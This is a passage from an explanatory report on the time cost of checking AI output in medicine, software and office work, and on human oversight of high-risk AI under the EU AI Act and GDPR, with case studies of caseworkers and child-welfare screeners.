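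These scores probably exaggerate how much doctors would edit. One clinician's reply serves as the correct answer, but another clinician might have written something different, and a doctor may accept a draft that she would not have written. The Indian doctors did so most of the time. Dartmouth's headline about the study says that AI mistakes "can cost doctors time", but the researchers had not yet timed any editing. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text.

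Better drafts seem possible. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians reviewed drafts for 51 messages and judged that those from two hospital-managed systems were better than Epic's and would take less effort to edit. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of which corrections take doctors the most time. Messages that interpreted clinical information took longest to correct individually, but scheduling corrections took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Giving the model access to the clinic's calendar might therefore save more time than improving its medical knowledge.

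The most recent evidence from ordinary practice is still mixed. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a study in which patients waited longer for replies after the tool was introduced, although replies were faster when clinicians used the drafts. Clinicians' after-hours work did not fall. Waiting time is a poor measure of workload because a message can sit unopened for hours. Clinicians may also use drafts mainly for messages that are easy to answer, which could explain the faster replies.

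There is therefore no good evidence yet that newer models have changed the time result, but they could. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept drafts spent 19 more seconds before acting, while those who started with a blank reply spent 88 seconds writing. If a draft needed no changes and took no longer to check, it could save up to about 69 seconds per message. A trial with current models would need to randomly assign messages to come with or without a draft, time the doctors, and have other clinicians check the sent replies for errors.

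## Checking AI output in software and office work

A doctor can read an AI-drafted reply to a patient in under a minute, but a software developer may have to check hundreds of lines of AI-written code that other programs depend on. Recent evidence suggests that AI coding tools help people write much more code but increase the amount of finished software far less, partly because colleagues take longer to review the code. In office work, the clearest time savings come from short pieces of writing, which are quick to check.

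### Why checking is a different job

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden" in an article for The Conversation, republished by the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Someone writing a report usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking one finds it hard to know when to stop because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take.

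Suppose that 40 of every 100 AI-written reports contain a serious error, and that each careful reading catches half of the remaining faulty reports. The first reading catches 20. Of the 80 reports that pass, 20 are faulty, so a report that passes has a 25% chance of containing an error. A second reading that finds no error lowers the chance to 14%, and a third to 8%. Each reading takes as much time as the last but removes less risk. In practice, later readings may achieve even less, because a person who overlooked an error once may overlook it again.

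Feigh adds that fluent text seems more credible, and that people remember what they wrote better than what they only read. Finding an error also starts another round of correcting and checking. Writing produces visible progress, but an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, so people can become less vigilant when the AI is usually right.

News coverage has exaggerated Feigh's argument. The headline of *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) also says that the errors are "erasing any productivity gains". Feigh writes that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax", and she cites studies that found real gains. She argues for measuring the total resources needed to produce trustworthy work, including checking, instead of the speed of the first draft.

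### When AI saves time

That test can be written as a formula. Let *t* be the time a task takes without AI, *p* the time to prompt the AI and wait for its answer, *c* the time to check the answer, *e* the chance that it needs repair, and *r* the time a repair takes. AI saves time only if

*p* + *c* + *e* × *r* < *t*

Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With AI, prompting takes 10 minutes and checking takes 30, and checking catches every error. If the output is wrong, the worker spends 10 minutes working out what happened and then does the whole task by hand, so a repair takes 70 minutes.

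| Minutes per task | 10% of outputs need repair | 40% of outputs need repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 30 | 30 |
| Expected repair | 7 | 28 |
| Total with AI | 47 | 68 |
| Without AI | 60 | 60 |

The AI saves 13 minutes per task at the lower error rate and adds 8 minutes at the higher one. It breaks even when about 29% of outputs need repair. But even a perfect AI would save only 20 minutes if the worker still spent 30 minutes checking its output, so at low error rates the checking time matters more than the errors.

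The worker could instead ask the AI to try again. If every attempt takes the same 40 minutes and has the same chance *e* of failing, the average total is 40 / (1 − *e*) minutes, which is 44 minutes at a 10% error rate and 67 minutes at 40%. Retrying is slightly better than repairing by hand in this example, but it still loses time at the 40% rate.

The formula assumes that the finished work is equally good either way. A worker might reasonably spend a little more time to get a better result, and a worker who skips the check will seem to save a lot of time whatever the error rate.

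### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. They worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterward that it had made them 20% faster.

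METR's trial compared tasks with and without access to AI, so the 19% increase in completion time includes time spent prompting and waiting as well as checking. Feigh writes that completion times increased "when a verification step was included", but the trial did not add or remove a checking step.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after developers had started using agents, which can carry out multi-step coding tasks with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they now consider the trial's results unreliable. METR (2026) gives the raw figures from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

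| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

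Both later results are consistent with no benefit, but they probably understate it. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

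Agents also make working time harder to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so the time until the first task is finished no longer equals the time the developer spent on it. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that the newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. Developers now have even newer models, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI is saving them time.

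### More code and slower reviews

METR's trials measured time per task, but most companies also require a colleague to review new code. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it or asks for revisions. If AI produces code faster than people can review it, unreviewed pull requests pile up.

The best evidence on review comes from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used its records to compare firms before and after they adopted GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code. Firms adopted these tools at different times, so those that had not yet done so served as the comparison group. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes a November update that adds five months of data.

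| Change after adopting coding agents | August version (718 firms, data to March 2026) | November version (655 firms, data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | 13.7% more, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | 56.1% longer |

The August version had ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks, so the later estimate is a little above the earlier limit. The difference could be due to better agents or to firms learning to use them, but the sample of firms also changed.

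Reviewers took 59.9% longer to start on a pull request and 58.5% longer to finish once they had started. The second figure probably includes time spent waiting for the developer to respond to comments. If reviewers had been working that whole time, review labor would have more than doubled, because the number of pull requests also rose. But Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4%, while coding labor fell by 22.7%. These changes would cancel out if engineers had previously spent about 1.9 hours coding for every hour of reviewing. Firms with a higher ratio of coding to reviewing would have saved labor overall.

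The additional code does not seem to have caused more defects. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and since there were more pull requests, the number of bugs per pull request may have fallen. Woodruff had argued that most teams would start approving AI-written code without reading it, and he acknowledges that these results show otherwise. He thinks reviewers are catching the errors and sending the code back. The August version also found that a larger share of code needed revision, which fits this explanation. But he points out that firms that pay to track their engineers may be unusually disciplined, and that the records do not cover outages.

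Jellyfish's own analysis is more favorable on speed. In it, moving from no AI use to full use is associated with 113% more pull requests per engineer and a 24% fall in the typical time to complete a change, from 16.7 to 12.7 hours. This is a correlation across companies and weeks, so companies that were already fast may simply have used more AI. The measure of time may also cover different stages. Chen and Stratton's design is better suited to estimating AI's effect.

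### Why finished software rises less than code

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an even larger gap between code and finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from the original GitHub Copilot, which completes lines as the developer types, to Claude and Codex agents. The table shows the combined effect of adopting every kind of tool.

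| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with 1 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial gain. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects than Chen and Stratton partly because they measured individuals who took up the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that bought them. Developers may also adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would inflate the estimates. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching developers on recent activity and checking that new tools without AI did not have the same effect.

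They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much AI can help depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that neither can replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight, and both start at 1, the output of one stage is

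output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and adding even more code raises it no further. Increasing output beyond that requires more human effort or an AI that can do some of the human work.

According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton simulate a 57.8% rise in software output by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and a 341.4% rise if it speeds up as much as coding. Five-year projections about AI are very uncertain, but the gap gives employers a strong reason to shorten reviews. An employer could do that by making code easier to understand or by having reviewers check less of it, and approval times wouldn't show which.

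Releasing more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

### The reviewers' side

Newer surveys suggest why reviews take longer. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. All the developers worked at one large software company, and most of the researchers work at Microsoft. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code.

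Developers complained that pull requests had become larger and more frequent, and that some authors did not take responsibility for what the AI had written. An author who does not check the code leaves that work to the reviewer, who knows less about what the author asked the AI for. In the survey, 56% said they now spent more effort verifying that a change addressed the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

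AI has also improved parts of the job. Most respondents (71%) said that their reviews had shifted toward questions such as design and intent, and only 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said this was possible because AI tools had already cleared up the minor faults. Developers reported that AI review tools helped with speed and quality, yet those who used the tools found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code than other developers did. The tools may still save time, because developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use them.

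Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. But engineers elsewhere report the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so had an interest in the result.

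### Where office workers save time

Some of the clearest evidence that AI saves time comes from studies of writing. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked professionals to write short documents such as press releases and emails. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work about 18% better. The tasks were short and self-contained and required little fact-checking, so checking and correcting the output took little time.

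Customer service agents can also check AI output quickly, since they can read a suggested reply in seconds and the customer's response soon shows whether it worked. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) studied the gradual rollout of an AI assistant that suggested replies to support agents during online chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little.

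Checking matters more when the AI is less suited to the task. In a study of management consultants, the researchers chose one task outside the AI's abilities, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. On tasks that suited the model, they worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had. Feigh cites the study but attributes the wrong answers to people working outside their own expertise, rather than to a task outside the AI's abilities.

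Activity logs can show whether such savings appear in an ordinary working week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment run with Microsoft and 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms randomly gave some workers access to the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. On average, workers offered the assistant spent over an hour less per week on email, but about as long in meetings. This is good evidence of a real saving because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the logs can't separate time spent checking a draft from time spent writing one, and the study used much older models than people have now.

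### Longer hours from checking or from extra tasks

AI can lengthen the working week even when it makes every task quicker, because people may take on more tasks. The earlier example shows that a record of hours can look similar whether people are doing more tasks or taking longer on each one.

| | Tasks per week | Minutes per task | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 60 | 30 |
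| With AI, 40% of outputs need repair | 30 | 68 | 34 |
| With AI, 10% need repair, and the worker takes on more | 42 | 47 | 33 |

In the second row, the worker puts in four more hours but completes no more tasks. In the third, she works three more hours and completes 40% more tasks. A better AI would solve the problem in the second row but might lengthen the hours in the third even further. Researchers need to count tasks as well as hours to tell the two cases apart.

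Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye observed both causes during eight months of fieldwork at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They watched people at work and interviewed more than 40 of them, and described what they found in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but employees who used it worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks, handled more tasks at once and let work spread into their breaks and evenings.

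Much of this extra work came from new tasks. For example, AI made it possible for product managers and designers to start writing code, which engineers then had to review and correct. The study shows how AI can make work more intense, but it covered one company, had no comparison group, and relied on observation and interviews, which don't measure how many hours AI added.

Taking on more tasks also makes it hard to say how productive people have become. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it may not matter much to the project, and the researcher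 might never have built it without AI.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know that developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

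### Eleven hours saved and 6.4 hours spent

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who work mainly on computers. Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting".

| Part of the 6.4 hours | Hours per week |
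|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing its mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Checking and fixing therefore take about 3.9 of the 6.4 hours, and most of the rest counts as prompting in the break-even formula. Hinds and colleagues write that botsitting is using up the gains, but subtracting all 6.4 hours from the 11 would still leave 4.6 hours saved. Respondents may also have already subtracted this work when they estimated their savings, in which case they save the full 11 hours. However, the 6.4 hours are only 37% of the time people spend on AI. The total is therefore about 17 hours, including learning the tools and using them to produce work. If respondents ignored all of that time in their estimates, AI would be taking more time than it saves.

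The survey can't show which is right because every figure is self-reported, and people in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The Work AI Institute, which published the index, belongs to Glean, which sells workplace AI. Glean's product is meant to supply the background information that workers say they spend the most time giving AI, so the company benefits from the finding.

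People who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33% among those who reported the least benefit. Careful checking may have helped improve their work, but people with more demanding jobs might also both check more and gain more.

Only 13% of respondents said that their organization was performing significantly better because of AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a similar lag, with gains in labor productivity that had not yet fully appeared in revenue. Time spent checking AI output could contribute to that gap, but so could the ordinary delay between finishing work and selling it.

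### When someone else does the checking

Workers can make AI look faster by passing its output on unchecked. In the example with a 10% error rate, skipping the check and repair cuts the worker's time from 47 minutes to 10. If each missed error costs other people *L* minutes, checking saves time overall only when

*L* > *r* + *c* / *e*

At a 10% error rate, a check is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 370 minutes, compared with 145 minutes at a 40% error rate. It can therefore make sense to check less as AI improves, as long as mistakes waste little time. But a worker who skips the check saves the 37 minutes, and a colleague or customer usually has to deal with the error, so people have a reason to skip checks that their organization would want them to make.

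Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Hinds and colleagues give a figure of 69% for "botshitting", their term for passing on work that people haven't checked or don't understand, but this also counts people who used unapproved tools, which is a different problem. A more direct measure is the 41% who sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain.

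People seem to spend less time dealing with AI output they receive from others than checking their own, at least in the hours they report. Futurism describes a survey of 1,150 desk workers in which 40% had received "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month, or less than an hour a week. That figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which could do the most harm. Lockey and Gillespie mention that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to apologize for AI-generated errors in a report the government had paid A$440,000 for.

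The extra checking may also fall on a few people, because only an expert can judge some kinds of work. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that overloaded expert reviewers may resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI more and approve its work faster. They do not measure how often this happens. Such losses would matter in software, where people already familiar with the code carry out 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. New engineers need time to learn the code before they can check it well.

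## The European Union's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI. The Act classes certain systems as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a disability pension. Organizations will have to assign overseers who can understand, override and stop these systems. But the Act doesn't limit how many cases each person oversees or set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

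### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The table lists the five abilities overseers need, with invented examples from an office that handles benefit claims.

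| Overseers must be able to | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Knowing that the software often misreads income from self-employment |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a confident recommendation can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 is a ranking, not an 80% chance of fraud |
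| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Granting a pension that the software recommended refusing |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting all recommendations after a faulty update |

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. Either way, the Act requires the provider to make these abilities possible "as appropriate and proportionate", which does not ensure that people use them. For example, a caseworker may have a clear explanation and an override button but never have time to use them.

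Article 14 requires more than one overseer only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so one person is enough for other uses, such as assessing a benefit claim. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

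### What the organization using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A benefits office must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system's use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell claimants that it uses the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. As a public authority, it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

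Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers, under Article 14. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office using the system decides how much time a caseworker has for each claim.

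### When the duties begin

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as employment and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
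| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before the duties began | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

A private company's existing system stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A benefits office that starts using software in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

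The 2026 regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it allows the European Commission to limit the oversight requirements for AI in some products, including medical devices, if the law on those products already gives equal protection. It also weakened a separate duty on AI training for all staff who use AI. Employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. High-risk systems must still have competent, trained overseers. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Article 26, and these could give more detail on staffing.

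### The data-protection rule that already applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, such as when national law authorizes the decision and includes safeguards.

This rule still applies if an office has someone approve every recommendation without reading it. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated if it is made without meaningful human intervention. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance, from July 2025, requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including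 those the algorithm did not use.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains how the two laws differ. The GDPR rule is most naturally read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. Under the AI Act, an overseer must be able to intervene effectively but need not be involved in every case. The paper argues that good oversight of the kind the AI Act requires may protect people better than a formal check of every case. For a benefits office, the difference between the laws means that a caseworker has to look at each claim because of the GDPR more than the AI Act.

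### How long a claim might take

Suppose a benefits office receives 480 claims a day, and software recommends granting or refusing each one. EU law does not specify how long a person must spend reviewing each case, so the minutes in the table are assumptions.

| Caseworker's task | Clear claim | Doubtful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and its evidence | 4 | 12 |
| Read the recommendation, its confidence score and the reasons for it | 1 | 3 |
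| Compare the data the software used with the evidence | 2 | 6 |
| Decide whether to follow, change or disregard the recommendation | 1 | 5 |
| Record the decision, the reasons and any override | 2 | 4 |
| Total minutes | 10 | 30 |

The AI Act requires the office to keep automatic logs but doesn't require caseworkers to write down why they agreed or disagreed with the software. The recommendation to record every override comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and it wrote the voluntary checklist for them, not for national benefits offices.

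If three quarters of the claims are clear, the average is 15 minutes per claim. A caseworker who spends six hours a day on claims can finish 24, so the office needs 20 caseworkers. Without the software, caseworkers would skip the second and third tasks and average 10.5 minutes, so 14 of them would be enough. Software that only makes recommendations therefore adds work here, unless it also shortens another task, for instance by summarizing the evidence.

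The office could save time if national law let it grant some claims automatically. Suppose the software grants 60% of claims by itself, all of them clear. The office then needs 12 caseworkers, who spend an average of 9 minutes per claim received. Their time falls by 40% instead of 60% because they still handle the doubtful claims, which take longer, much as triage in breast screening leaves radiologists with the riskier mammograms. Nobody would review a claim that the software granted by mistake unless the office audited a sample.

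The office could instead have two people review the doubtful claims. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If a second caseworker spent 30 minutes on each doubtful claim, the average time per claim would rise to 22.5 minutes and the office would need 30 caseworkers. The number of caseworkers needed for the same claims and software therefore ranges from 12 to 30.

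### What the law leaves open

A manager could also hire only eight caseworkers and give each of them 60 claims a day. That leaves six minutes per claim, which is less time than even a clear claim takes in the example. The AI Act sets no numerical limit that would rule this out, though a regulator could argue that the caseworkers lack the "necessary support" or that their review is not meaningful under the GDPR.

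The EDPS checklist is more specific about working conditions. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. But each organization has to choose its own maximum workload.

Some organizations may be able to avoid the high-risk duties. In December 2025, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, published a report on AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA (2025) warns that organizations can avoid the duties for systems that perform simple or preparatory tasks, such as file handling, even though errors in these tasks can affect people's rights. If software loses a medical certificate while sorting a claim, the caseworker may refuse the claim without knowing the certificate exists.

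It is also unclear how to prove that oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two approaches. Auditors can use a checklist to see whether the required measures exist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. Checklists are cheaper, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers detailed questions for employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust the software's rankings. But an employer could answer every question well even if its overseers missed most errors.

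Counting overrides isn't enough to establish whether human oversight works, just as counting dismissed alerts isn't enough to establish alert fatigue. If caseworkers override 2% of recommendations but the software is wrong 10% of the time, they catch at most a fifth of its errors.

The EDPS recommends tracking the share of errors that people detect and, where it is safe, planting errors in their work to see whether they respond. If the benefits office plants 20 wrong recommendations and caseworkers catch 16, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. Reviewing 200 planted claims at 15 minutes each would take caseworkers 50 hours. A large office could easily spare that time once a year, but a small one might find it a burden.

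### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents that called for such oversight. They included 23 passed or proposed laws, and the paper discusses the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Green found that the policies seldom cited evidence that oversight works. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

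His second objection is that relying on such a policy anyway can make it easier for a government to adopt a bad system. Suppose an agency wants to use software that often gets benefit claims wrong, and it tells critics that a caseworker will make the final decision. If caseworkers rarely correct the software, claimants are no better protected, but the agency has answered its critics. When a wrong refusal comes to light, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker.

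Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms entirely or let them decide alone.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that only requires a human to sign off. The Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. But the Act doesn't require the public approval that Green wants, and an agency can start using a system without testing whether its own caseworkers catch errors.

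Official bodies now share much of his concern. The EDPS checklist, which builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that oversight is no substitute for sound design. It states that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until its makers have fixed the problem. FRA found that many providers focus on human oversight to reduce risk, although overseers may rely too much on a system or miss its mistakes. FRA based its study on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The study is useful evidence of what providers do, but it did not measure how many errors overseers catch.

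The medical experiments only partly support Green, because software errors misled the mammogram readers in Nottingham but not the most experienced readers of brain scans. People's ability to correct a machine seems to depend on who they are and what else they know about the case.

### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this in real decisions. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to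 decide against it.

For some time, the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so some families' scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from the first 17 months, excluding cases where the law gave the screeners no choice.

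| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Cases with that label by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Among cases with the same low displayed score, screeners investigated those the software had underestimated about twice as often as the others. If they had simply followed the software, the rates would have been the same. More than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% for the other cases in that score range.

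Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Even when a "mandatory" label was wrong, the investigation rate was only nine percentage points lower than for all cases with that label. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

The screeners also took the software into account. After it was introduced, they investigated about the same share of reports as before, around 45%, but chose more of the cases it rated as risky. The share of investigations that led to services or involved a family already receiving them rose from 37% to 44%. The county therefore seems to have chosen its investigations better without doing more of them, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The study did not measure how long screeners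 spent on each call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several conditions that probably helped. Screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which often contained the correct information that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Staff who start with the software might never develop that skill, which is a good reason for the EDPS's advice to test people periodically without the software.

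Most of the scoring errors were small, and the corrected score is itself only a prediction, so a screener who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. The screeners may also not have noticed any errors. The software could have missed a family's long history of problems and scored the family too low, while the screener saw that history in the records and ordered an investigation because of it. This still protects the child, but it depends on the screener examining the case herself, and an office cuts that work when it gives caseworkers only a few minutes per claim.

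The study shows that Green's pessimism does not hold everywhere, but it doesn't refute his proposal. He wants agencies to provide evidence like Allegheny's, preferably before they start using the software.

### When the recommendation is discriminatory

Correcting a biased recommendation may be harder than correcting a data error, because the person overseeing the AI may share the bias or have a financial reason to go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

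The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well or repaid more. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. They told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

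| | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | Favored women and Germans |
| Fair AI | No longer favored women, but the bias toward Germans remained |
| Generic AI | Favored men and Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They did not follow either closely, choosing the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap in grades was fairly large. Yet the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men. The researchers' warning did not prevent this, which casts doubt on the part of Article 14 that relies on awareness of automation bias.

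The experiment was a demanding test of oversight because the professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance and not on fairness, and the generic AI predicted that performance better, with about 91% accuracy against 85%. Someone who followed it might have been trying to earn more rather than failing to notice the discrimination. The result doesn't show what the same people would have done if their employer had asked them to prevent discrimination and rewarded them for it.

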